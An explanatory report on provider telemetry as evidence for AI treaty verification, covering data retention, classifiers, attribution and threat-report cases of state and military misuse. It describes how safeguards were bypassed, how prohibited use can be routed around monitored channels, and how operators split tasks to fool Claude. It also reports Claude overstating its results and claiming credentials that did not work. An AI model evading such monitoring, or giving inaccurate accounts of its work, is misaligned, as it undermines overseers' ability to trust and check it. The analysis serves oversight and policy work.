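# AI provider telemetry as a way to verify how states use commercial models, and its loss on air-gapped networks and with open weights

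## What does an AI provider record, and what would a treaty verifier want to know?

An AI provider is a company that runs a trained model and sells access to it. Most people who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini never hold a copy of the model. They type into an app, or their software sends a request through a programming interface (an API), and the provider's servers run the model and return an answer. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and a model that a provider runs for customers over a network is called a hosted model. Because every request passes through machines the provider controls, the provider can record who holds the account, how they paid, where they connected from, what they asked and what the model replied. These records are called provider telemetry.

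Governments and armed forces use hosted models too, so providers' records might also help verify a treaty limiting what states do with AI. Each party to such a treaty would want some way to check on the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that make one party more confident that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Most proposals concentrate on computing hardware, because inspectors can count chips. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* also lists a system's "uses at inference time" among the things a party might want to verify, and counting chips reveals very little about how a system is used.

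Suppose a state has pledged, in an agreement with a rival, not to use language models to select targets. A planning staff of 200 in its armed forces uses a commercial model every day to translate documents, summarise reports and draft supply schedules, all of which the pledge allows. The verifier, the body or state that judges whether a party is keeping an agreement, wants to know whether anyone on that staff also uses the model to select targets. AI providers do keep records of how their models are used, and what they record determines what the verifier could hope to find.

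### From login to deletion

Suppose one of the 200 opens an ordinary consumer account. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company collects a name, contact details, date of birth, payment information and transaction history, and in some cases evidence of identity or age. When the officer connects, OpenAI logs the IP address, time, browser and device, and infers a general location from the IP address. It also collects the officer's prompts and any uploaded files. OpenAI keeps conversations until the user deletes them, then normally removes them within 30 days.

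API use produces different records because an organisation's own software sends the requests under the organisation's account, so the provider may see one customer even when 200 people are using the model. OpenAI separates what it calls system data (account details, billing, usage statistics) from customer content. Its abuse-monitoring logs contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are automated systems that score an exchange for signs of prohibited use. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. Anthropic, which makes Claude, also deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days unless an exception applies, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

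A model working as an agent requests actions, such as a web search or a shell command, and what the provider can see depends on whose machine carries them out. Anthropic's *API and data retention* distinguishes tools that run on Anthropic's servers from tools that run in the customer's own environment. Code execution runs on Anthropic's servers, and Anthropic may keep data from those sessions for up to 30 days. Shell commands and text editing run on the customer's side, where the provider can see only the command the model requested and whatever result the customer's software sends back. If that software copied a ranked list of sites into a strike-planning database, the provider would not see the copying.

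Anthropic keeps records of safety-flagged chats longest. When its classifiers flag a chat as a breach of its usage policy, it keeps the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, whereas it deletes an ordinary API prompt within about a month. A year later, the provider could probably still show that the planning staff had paid for a large volume of use, but it would have the text only of exchanges flagged at the time. The classifiers look for breaches of the company's rules, so they might not flag a request to choose targets unless somebody had written the pledge into those rules.

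### Who holds the records

Large customers can negotiate a contract term called zero data retention, under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. Anthropic still keeps the classifier results, and may keep the content too where it needs to combat misuse. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a further arrangement from OpenAI, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's related requests. The text stays on the customer's infrastructure or is held by OpenAI, encrypted with keys that only the customer controls. OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of an alert but none of the text.

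In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its strongest models. The reason given in its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* is that classifiers can detect state-sponsored espionage and similar campaigns only by looking across many requests. Many customers in regulated industries found the requirement difficult. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's response, which lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account and sends the flags to the customer's own staff. This is sensible for a bank, but if a state's planning staff used the same arrangement, the party under inspection would hold the log and receive the warnings.

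A state can also rent the same model through another company's cloud, where the contract determines who holds the records. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that customers who wanted that model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models, had to let Amazon send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. Amazon has since reversed this. Its cloud arm, AWS, now stores the content and may review it, and the model's developer does not receive it, according to AWS's *Data retention*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS generally keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, but for most OpenAI models keeps only the traffic that classifiers flag.

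Microsoft likewise does not share with OpenAI the prompts that customers send to OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. But when customers use Claude through the same Microsoft service, Foundry, Anthropic is the data processor. Two officers using Foundry could therefore leave their records with different companies, depending on which model each used.

Products for governments let the provider see even less. In Claude for Government, a version for US agencies, transcripts stay on the user's workstation and the service records only metadata about each request, according to Anthropic's *Security and data handling*. A log of tool calls also stays on the workstation. Secret work needs a classified cloud, meaning data-centre services that are accredited for secret material and run by the state or a cleared contractor. A provider may keep some role there. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of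 War* (2026) describes the company running its own safety stack (the classifiers, filters and monitoring around a model) with cleared staff involved.

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or to the provider. Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that customers host and control on their own premises, with software delivered on a portable drive, and Gemini has been generally available on it since August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025). A state can also download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone may copy, and run it on its own machines without a provider.

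| How the state runs the model | Account and usage records | Prompts and outputs | Safety flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Provider | Provider, usually until the user deletes them | Provider |
| API, default terms | Provider | Provider, up to about 30 days | Provider |
| API, zero data retention | Provider | Customer, if it keeps them; provider only in exceptional cases | Provider, customer or both |
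| Another company's cloud | Usually the cloud company | Cloud company or model developer, by contract; sometimes neither | Whichever company runs the abuse detection |
| Classified cloud | State or cleared contractor | Inside the classified environment; holder depends on the contract | Provider's cleared staff may see them, if the contract allows |
| Air-gapped network | State | State | State, if it runs any classifiers |
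| Downloaded weights | State, if it keeps any | State, if it keeps any | State, if it runs any classifiers |

Whoever holds the prompts and outputs usually holds the tool call records too, except, as noted above, for actions on the customer's own machines. The table lists who holds each record, but not whether they would be willing or legally able to show it to a foreign inspector.

### What the verifier would need

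Even if the planning staff used the API on default terms and the provider handed over everything it had, the verifier would still need to know that the accounts belonged to the staff. This is attribution, the judgement that a particular state or organisation is behind an account. An invoice to a defence ministry nearly settles the question, but the provider has to work from indirect clues when the staff use personal accounts or go through a reseller, which passes many customers' requests to a model through its own accounts.

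The pledge forbids using the model for a particular purpose, which is harder to verify because the provider has only text. A request to rank twelve bridges by daily traffic could belong to an evacuation plan, a repair budget or a strike list. The UN Scientific Advisory Board raises the possibility of verifying whether an AI system is in use in a particular sector, such as healthcare, finance or the military. That would not be enough here, because everyone already knows the planning staff is military and the dispute is about which military tasks it gives the model.

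The provider also has to keep the records until a verifier asks for them. If it deletes ordinary prompts after 30 days, an inspector who comes once a year would find about a twelfth of that year's. The verifier may also need the records quickly, because proof that a model chose targets may be of little use if it arrives after the strikes.

The verifier also needs reason to believe that the log is authentic, meaning that nobody has invented, altered or removed entries. The provider may well be a company under the jurisdiction of one of the parties, and if the customer holds the log, the inspected state could edit it. A tamper-evident log, built so that others can detect later changes, would help. Anthropic keeps what it describes as a tamper-proof log, but it records when the company's own reviewers open retained conversations. This protects customers against the company's staff, but an outsider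 can't use it to check whether the customer's own record is complete.

Even with authentic records, a verifier needs to know how often requests are misclassified. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 200 officers sends 20 requests a day on 250 working days, for a total of a million requests a year, and that 100 of these are requests to select targets. If a classifier trained to detect such requests catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one innocent request in a thousand, the verifier receives about 90 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, so only about one flag in twelve is correct. A staff that never broke the pledge would also produce about 1,000 flags. If the false alarm rate were actually 1.1 in a thousand, that innocent staff would produce 1,100, slightly more than the guilty staff in the first example. The verifier therefore can't interpret the total without knowing the error rate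 quite precisely, and somebody would have to read the flagged exchanges to tell whether the staff had broken the pledge.

The inspected state will probably resist that reading. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a trade-off between transparency and security, in which information a state discloses for verification can reveal other strategic information. A planning staff's prompts are an extreme case because they might contain the plans themselves.

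The remaining requirement is completeness, meaning that the records cover all of the use in question. How complete the records must be depends on what the verifier is trying to establish.

### Showing a breach and showing compliance

One record may be enough to prove that a prohibited use occurred. If the verifier has an authentic exchange in which an identified member of the staff asks the model to choose targets, and the context rules out an innocent explanation, the state has broken its pledge. This is true even if the provider has deleted every other request or the staff also uses other models.

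The claim that no prohibited use occurred covers every request on every system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks: checking that the uses a state declares comply with the rules, and checking that there are no undeclared uses. If the state in the example declared its 200 accounts and let the provider search them, that would partly accomplish the first task. The second would require evidence that no officer has another account, that no air-gapped copy is running elsewhere, and that nobody has installed a downloaded model on a separate server. A provider cannot supply this evidence because it sees only its own service.

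A clean search of partial records is also weak evidence of compliance if the state knows which use goes unrecorded. Suppose the records cover 80% of the staff's use and reviewers recognise half of the prohibited requests they see. If ten prohibited requests were spread at random across the staff's systems, each would have a 40% chance of discovery, and the chance of missing all ten would be 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6%. A clean search would then be strong evidence of compliance. But a state that means to cheat can send all ten through the unrecorded 20%, and reviewers would miss every one. Raising coverage to 95% would not change that result if the state knew where the remaining 5% lay.

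Records of the logged channel might still deter some violations, since an officer who wanted help with targets would have to find a model elsewhere, perhaps a weaker one. Baker and colleagues hope to prevent such unmonitored use by accounting for the use of known data centres and searching for hidden ones. However, their proposals cover thousands of high-end chips running for months and deliberately exclude smaller activities. The daily questions of 200 people would almost certainly need far less computing power, so a state could pass every check on its large data centres and still run the planning staff's model on a few servers outside the scheme.

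## How does a provider work out that a state is behind an account?

Before a verifier can use a provider's records, someone has to connect an account to a state. AI companies already try to do this because they refuse customers from some countries, must obey export controls, and want to keep hostile intelligence services off their models. They check customers at sign-up, scan how those customers use the model, and pass a small share of accounts to human investigators, who may eventually name a government.

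### Checks on the customer

According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, people can start using ChatGPT without verifying a phone number, and API customers have to verify one only to generate their first key. One of the 200 planning officers could therefore sign up with a private email address and a personal bank card, and nothing in the account details would point to the armed forces.

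In some cases providers also ask for proof of identity. TechRadar reported in April 2026 that Anthropic was introducing identity checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, users who are asked to verify their identity must show a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anyone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and business registration number. An outside company, Persona Identities, holds the images, which Anthropic can view through Persona's platform.

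OpenAI likewise compares a selfie with a government-issued ID when it verifies organisations that use its API. One ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Techzine's *OpenAI set to require ID verification for access to future AI models*. That limits one person to about four organisations a year, but a planning staff of 200 has 200 IDs. The checks establish that a real person with a genuine ID opened the account, but they are much weaker evidence of who employs that person, since an officer would also have a genuine passport.

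Anthropic also refuses customers from certain regions, including China. Companies from those regions got round the ban through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic extended it to any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of a barred jurisdiction, wherever it operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such a jurisdiction.

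A provider can't enforce the ownership rule with a form alone. A registration number leads to a company register, which may list a holding company in a third country, whose owner is in yet another country. A front company whose registered owner is a private individual would probably pass. The rule also complicates verification, because if the planning staff belongs to a barred state, it can't open an account honestly and will disguise its use of the model from the start.

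Providers vet customers most strictly for access to abilities they consider too dangerous for general sale. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available and Claude Mythos 5.2 as restricted to approved partners. For the previous version, the partners were vetted organisations in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

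The provider knows who these customers are before they send a prompt, but it may not know who is typing. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic has seen misuse in which someone stole or misappropriated a business customer's credentials. The company said such cases were difficult to detect unless it could monitor the traffic.

### The June 2026 order on foreign access

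In June 2026 the US government demanded a kind of vetting that Anthropic could not carry out. On June 12, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company received an export control directive to suspend access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

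The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time" (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

The identity checks that Anthropic had begun in the spring were not much help here. The company used them in only a few situations, and it accepted driving licences, which often don't record citizenship. A business's registration number didn't show the nationality of each employee. API customers may also build products for thousands of their own users, who don't deal with Anthropic directly.

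The order arose from a dispute over Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had bypassed them to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied with the order but objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a commercial model. In later tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities.

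On June 26 the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised to cooperate more closely with the government. GovConWire reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also attributed the decision to coordination between the company and the government.

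So the order ended without Anthropic sorting its users by nationality. The episode shows that Anthropic couldn't do this within hours for its existing customers, but not how well it could do it with several months' notice. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that AI developers and their customers now have to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. Even good controls would only roughly indicate state use, because most foreigners don't work for a government and a state can pay someone of a permitted nationality to hold the account.

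### Detecting suspicious use

Because vetting reveals so little about purpose, providers rely heavily on monitoring what customers do. Their main tools are classifiers, which can flag or block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably innocent, and it made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers instead, so a programmer with an innocent request loses little. The wide margin is therefore a reasonable way to stop attacks, but it also makes a single flag poor evidence about the person who triggered it.

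Providers can also use probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its text. While a model produces an answer, it computes long lists of numbers. Developers can record these over many harmful and harmless exchanges, then look for a combination that separates the two. A probe needs little extra computation because the model has to compute the numbers anyway. It may also catch a request in disguised wording, provided the numbers reflect what the request is actually about.

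Both methods struggle when somebody splits a forbidden task into harmless pieces. Anthropic gives a related example, best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one gets through. Each attempt may look ordinary on its own, so the provider has to compare many exchanges to find patterns like these.

A provider can have a model write a short summary of each conversation, group the summaries by similarity, and describe each group. An analyst can then read a few hundred descriptions instead of a million conversations. If forty apparently unrelated accounts spent the same week mapping the network of one chemical company, their conversations would probably fall into the same group.

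Links between accounts provide further evidence. Accounts may share a bank card, a device, a network address or a long prompt copied word for word, so finding one account can expose the rest. In June 2026, Anthropic described a risk score that combines an actor's activity in the Claude app, the programming tool Claude Code and the API. The score reflects the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the observed or potential impact. It uses outside threat intelligence and the company's own classifiers.

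The limited alerts that OpenAI is introducing, described earlier, would make attribution harder because an investigator could not open an uploaded memo that named a ministry unless the customer chose to share it.

How far back any of these methods can reach depends on how long the provider keeps the text. Under Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, consumer chats on Claude are kept until the user deletes them, and then for up to 30 more days. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets a default of 55 days for the Gemini API. Google Cloud, which sells Gemini to larger organisations, may log prompts for longer when its classifiers detect suspicious activity. The OpenAI and Anthropic periods below were in force in November 2026, and Google's come from its current documentation.

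| Service | What the provider keeps | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Prompts, responses and classifier results in abuse logs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Claude API, most models | Prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days by default |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, version 5 onwards | Prompts and outputs | At least 30 days, with a temporary exemption for some businesses using Fable |
| Claude, flagged chats | Prompts and outputs; classifier scores | Up to 2 years; up to 7 years |
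| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs | 55 days |
| Google Cloud, frontier models | Prompts and responses, inside the customer's environment | Up to 30 days |
| Google Cloud, suspicious activity | Prompts | Up to 90 days |

OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for particular customers and models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have people review it. But it has to notify the customer in writing beforehand, and a state customer would then know to move its sensitive work elsewhere.

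### From a suspicious account to a named state

People take over once automated systems flag something worth investigating. According to *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic's team gets leads from detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Investigators review the actor's activity and methods, and identify who is responsible "where the evidence allows". Anthropic labels each group it tracks with GTG, for "generative threat group", and a number, so it can describe what a group did without settling who runs it.

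Language is the easiest clue to collect and among the easiest to fake, because the model itself is an excellent translator. Working hours are harder to fake. A team that sends requests from nine to six Beijing time and stops for Chinese public holidays is probably in China, although Singapore, Manila and Perth share the same time zone. A disciplined unit could hide this pattern by working nights for months, or blur it by running an AI agent around the clock.

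A network address is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can rent a server abroad or route traffic through one. Infrastructure is stronger evidence when it links the account to activity investigators already know about. If the account's user controls a server that security companies saw in an earlier intrusion by a known group, an impostor would have needed access to that server and would have had to know of its link to the group. Even this isn't conclusive, since groups can share servers or break into each other's.

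Uploaded documents are often the most specific evidence. An officer who wants help with a draft may upload it with the unit's name in the header and a colleague's name in the file path. But a contractor, a thief or a rival government could upload the same draft, and a rival would have more reason to do so if the officer's ministry could then be accused of breaching a treaty. What users write about their employer can also mislead, because people who mention their jobs honestly when they want help with a performance review may lie about them to get a request past the safeguards.

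Several weak clues together can also be weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose that one account in a thousand in a provider's pool belongs to a state body, and that every such account uses the national language, keeps office hours and connects from the capital. Among the other accounts, one in ten uses the language, one in four keeps office hours and one in five connects from the capital.

The three clues tend to occur together, because an ordinary office worker in the capital has all three. If one in 20 of the other accounts has them all, an account that does has about a 2% chance of belonging to the state. If the clues were independent, only one in 200 of the other accounts would have all three, and the chance would be about 17%. A genuine internal document could raise the chance far more than another clue of the same general kind.

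Investigators express their remaining doubt as a level of confidence. In US intelligence practice, "high confidence" refers to the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, which can still be wrong. AI companies don't have to apply the same standard when they use the phrase, so readers also need to see the evidence and reasoning.

### The November 2025 espionage case

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that was using Claude Code to break into computer networks. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions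 succeeded.

The operators got past Claude's training by falsely claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software divided the attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, each of which looked legitimate by itself. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

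The persistence of the activity eventually led to its detection. At its peak the group was making thousands of requests, at a rate of several operations per second, faster than any person could type. Claude was receiving far more data than it was producing as text, a sign that it was sorting through stolen information rather than explaining things to a human reader. Over the next ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities.

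Those investigators could not assume that Claude's statements in the logs were true. Claude had frequently overstated its results, and had sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work or presented public information as a discovery. In general, an AI agent's logs are good evidence of what somebody asked the model to do and what the model reported, but the report may be false, so proving that an intrusion succeeded requires evidence from outside the conversation.

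The published account makes a strong case that the operation was large, skilled and mostly automated, but contains much less evidence that it was Chinese. Anthropic describes the group as well-resourced and professionally coordinated, and found evidence that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations. These findings and the choice of targets suggest a state or somebody working for one, but they would fit the intelligence services of several countries.

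There was also little distinctive software to compare with earlier attacks, because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that professional security testers use. This made the operation cheap and would also have made it harder for an outsider to trace.

In *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, Qasim (2025) reported that Anthropic had attributed the operation with "high confidence" and that Beijing had denied involvement. Several outside analysts noted that the company had not released indicators of compromise, technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' servers. Security firms use these to check whether the same activity appears in their own data and whether it overlaps with that of a group they already know.

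Anthropic's full report doesn't answer this objection, because it contains no such indicators. The company may have good reasons to keep them private, since publishing them could show the group what to change next time. It also shared information with the authorities and affected organisations, so some outsiders may have been able to check more than the public could. The attribution may well be right, but readers who have only the published account must take it largely on trust.

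Anthropic had good reason to ban the accounts whoever the operators were working for, because they were using them to break into networks. A treaty verifier's accusation against a state, however, would depend on the attribution, which is the part of the case that the public evidence supports least.

### Bans and sharing

Banning an account also ends the provider's view of the people behind it, who can open another account or switch to a competitor's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different AI models at different stages of their work, and cites a Chinese influence operator as an example. Each company may therefore see only part of an operation. Companies publish their cases partly for this reason, as Anthropic (2026) did in September when it reported further suspected state-sponsored groups.

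Governments receive some of this information before the public does. When the June 2026 controls ended, Anthropic promised to notify US officials quickly of significant patterns of misuse and to give them its threat intelligence reports before publication. It made no similar promise to other governments. In the espionage case, the public report came about two months after detection, so under a treaty that relied on publication, parties other than the United States would have waited that long to learn of the operation.

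## What have providers' records shown about state and military use?

Providers publish some of their investigators' findings in threat reports, which describe banned accounts and what their users were doing. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026 and is unusually detailed about military work. OpenAI has published such reports since February 2024. Both companies were enforcing their own rules rather than checking compliance with a treaty, but a verifier with the same records could have drawn conclusions from them, some quite strong.

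### Software for targeting and weapons

The case closest to the planning staff's pledge involved a user in China who built software for electronic warfare, which means detecting, jamming or deceiving an opponent's radar and communications. The software had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. It ranked an opponent's radars, missile sites and command posts by value and vulnerability, chose which to suppress first, and assigned jamming flights to them over several days. Partway through, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker and major air bases.

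Anthropic judged that the user was a defence researcher linked to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It based this judgement on account metadata and flagged content, and did not say how confident it was. It also mapped the suite onto the joint targeting cycle, the sequence in Western military doctrine of setting objectives, choosing targets, assigning forces and assessing the results. The functions Anthropic describes fall mostly in the middle of that sequence. Anthropic reports no strike or exercise that used the output.

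With these records, a verifier could say fairly confidently that somebody in China's military research system had used an American commercial model to build a targeting tool with Taiwan in mind. It is much less clear that this would breach a pledge not to select targets with language models. Claude wrote the program, but ordinary code could then rank the targets, and the pledge might not cover programming. Claude also drafted targeting instructions in Chinese, which is closer to a breach, but the scenario was simulated and could as easily have been part of a research project as a war plan. The user had also connected the suite to a self-hosted model on an internal network, and Anthropic would have no record of it if that model ever helped to choose real targets.

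An Iranian case fits the wording of the pledge better. The user had Claude analyse public data to develop targeting recommendations against US naval forces, and compiled handbooks for identifying and tracking their positions. The same account was also used to design software for Iranian state systems, which makes it more likely that the user worked for the state, but Anthropic describes the user only as "Iran-nexus", which could mean an official, a contractor or somebody hoping to become one.

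In northern Yemen, a group used several instances of Claude Code as a small engineering team to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic could infer that a test firing had failed because the group came back within hours to work out why. From these records, a verifier would have learned that the programme existed and roughly how far one part of it had progressed. But Anthropic saw only part of the work. It found no evidence that the group had fielded a working weapon, and it knew the group had already built simulation tools that ran offline.

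Anthropic linked nine accounts to a Russian group that was building software for a swarm of attack drones, though most of the accounts had done only ordinary freelance work. The drones were designed to select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision, and the users had begun testing the design with real hardware. The users claimed to have money from the Ministry of Defence and other state bodies, but Anthropic could not verify this and concluded that they were a small freelance team with ties to a regional university. If Russia had agreed to a ban on autonomous weapons, a verifier would have had detailed evidence of a forbidden design but very little evidence that the Russian state had ordered it.

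A user's documents can also contradict their cover story. One user posed as a manufacturer in the US defence sector while using Claude to write a Chinese-language proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system. Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer and that the intended customer was the PLA Navy, but could not identify the particular organisation.

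### Procurement and intelligence work

In two of Anthropic's cases, people used Claude for office work, buying goods in one and writing intelligence briefings in the other. The main user in the purchasing case was a self-identified procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, who used Claude to find suppliers and draft tender documents. The goods included German-made magnetic sensors, several thousand solar wafers for use in space, and oxygen systems for aircrew. The user also had a contract to build a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard.

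Most of these requests looked mundane individually. Emails to suppliers presented the buyer as an unnamed research organisation, and the user said the sensors were for civilian biomedical work. But in briefings for their director, the user acknowledged that European controls blocked direct supply and explained how to evade them by routing the goods through a third country.

Customs records might show sensors travelling from Germany to China and then to Russia, but the buyer could still claim an innocent purpose. The briefings show that the user knew about the controls and meant to get round them. That would be strong evidence of sanctions evasion, even though Anthropic couldn't confirm the military customer for every order. It wouldn't help verify a pledge on target selection.

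Another user, in China, described themselves as a defence intelligence writer who edited an internal publication and led a team of three. Over dozens of sessions they asked about foreign directed-energy weapons, such as a vehicle-mounted anti-drone microwave weapon that had become public only days earlier. They tried to identify the supplier of one component and drafted public-records requests to a foreign military programme office. They also had Claude draft briefings for senior party, military or state security leaders.

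Anthropic inferred from the breadth and method of the work that the user had state-grade training or experience. That inference is weaker evidence than the user's own description, since a good private analyst could use the same databases and report formats. Reading published material about another country's weapons is also ordinary intelligence work, which few treaties would forbid. A verifier would mainly have learned what the readers of these briefings wanted to know, which could matter a good deal to the country that built the weapon.

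### Police and intelligence services

The surveillance cases are closer to the daily work of a state. Anthropic words its conclusions about them differently from one case to the next.

| Users | Work they gave Claude | Anthropic's judgement of who they were |
|---|---|---|
| One subscriber in Mali | Designing a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Likely a consultant working with the state intelligence service |
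| 16 accounts in Iran | Surveillance tools and an interface to a central case-management system | Two units associated with paramilitary and domestic security bodies, with high confidence |
| Three linked operations in China | Monitoring petitioners, dissidents and overseas activists | A municipal cyber police unit, a police academy student and a local state security bureau |
| Users in China targeting religious groups | Dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | A government-aligned intelligence operation; one user claimed to be a state information security officer |
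| Users in China targeting Uyghurs in Syria | Profiling and recruiting informants | Government-aligned; a contractor rather than state security itself, with low confidence |
| Users in China monitoring public opinion | Daily briefings on dissidents and foreign media | A contractor for government clients, with medium confidence |
| A commercial surveillance developer | Profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Working for, or as part of, the vendor S2T Unlocking Cyberspace |

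The Malian records contained the system's design. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the component that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, although Malian law requires a court order for some of the records involved. This is better evidence of intent than a photograph of a server room. However, the finished platform runs local models on the state's own premises, so it stayed in use after banning the consultant stopped the design work. Anthropic could not tell from its records whose dossiers the platform went on to produce.

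In Iran, two units that shared no code or staff both used Claude to work on interfaces to the same central system, Arman. A file in Arman could hold a person's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year, though it may have had reasons to inflate the number. But two groups are unlikely to have invented the same internal system independently, so their records together are much better evidence of a state institution than either set alone.

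The Chinese police cases also show signs of an institution behind the user. One officer or contractor used Claude Code to query a government surveillance database and send daily reports to supervisors. A state security bureau wrote a manual for its method, including a prompt that told Claude to act as an intelligence analyst for the state. An employee secretly using a chatbot to save time would have little reason to write such a manual. But in the case of the police academy student, who persuaded Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", a term that covers coercive questioning and close monitoring, the published account gives no sign that anyone acted on the list.

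Some users revealed their activity to Anthropic without knowing they were using Claude. Anthropic accuses two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers to train their own models. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the PLA, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau, and from an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence.

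These people had chosen Chinese models, perhaps partly to keep their work away from American companies. The forwarding accidentally gave Anthropic a view of another provider's customers, and a verifier couldn't count on that happening again.

### Status reports edited with ChatGPT

OpenAI's cases depend even more on what users wrote about their own work. *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a government entity, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for an early-warning system. The system would compare transport bookings with police records to flag travel by people classed as high-risk and connected with Uyghurs. The user did not ask for help building it, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that any government body used it. A verifier could have concluded that somebody was proposing such a system, and might then have looked for it elsewhere.

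In a later case, a user asked ChatGPT in mid-October 2025 to plan a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. The model refused. Two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the user to Chinese law enforcement.

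The user's reports described a much larger effort called "cyber special operations", with more than 100 tactics for silencing critics at home and abroad. These included forging documents from a US county court and posing as American immigration officials. According to one report, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and other reports mentioned similar teams elsewhere. The user said these teams relied on locally run models, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Qwen. A single ChatGPT account therefore exposed the operation, even though the teams did most of their work without ChatGPT.

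OpenAI checked some of this against the open internet. It found that a hashtag from the status report had appeared on several platforms from late October, often posted by new accounts. The user had also described a website that published dissidents' personal details under the odd name "pro-Japan exhibition hall". That phrase was in the logo of a site that OpenAI had linked to a Chinese influence network in 2024. Another prompt described a false announcement of the dissident Jie Lijian's death, and Voice of America's Chinese service had reported such a rumour in 2023.

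Some of these matches are stronger evidence than others. Anybody could have read about the false death and claimed credit for it, but an obscure hashtag that spread within days of the campaign's launch is harder to explain unless the user had inside knowledge. Some of the user's admissions are also believable because they are unflattering. In one update, the user recorded over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 had received more than 300 shares or comments. The only evidence for the size of the workforce is the user's own account. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not prove or disprove all the claims.

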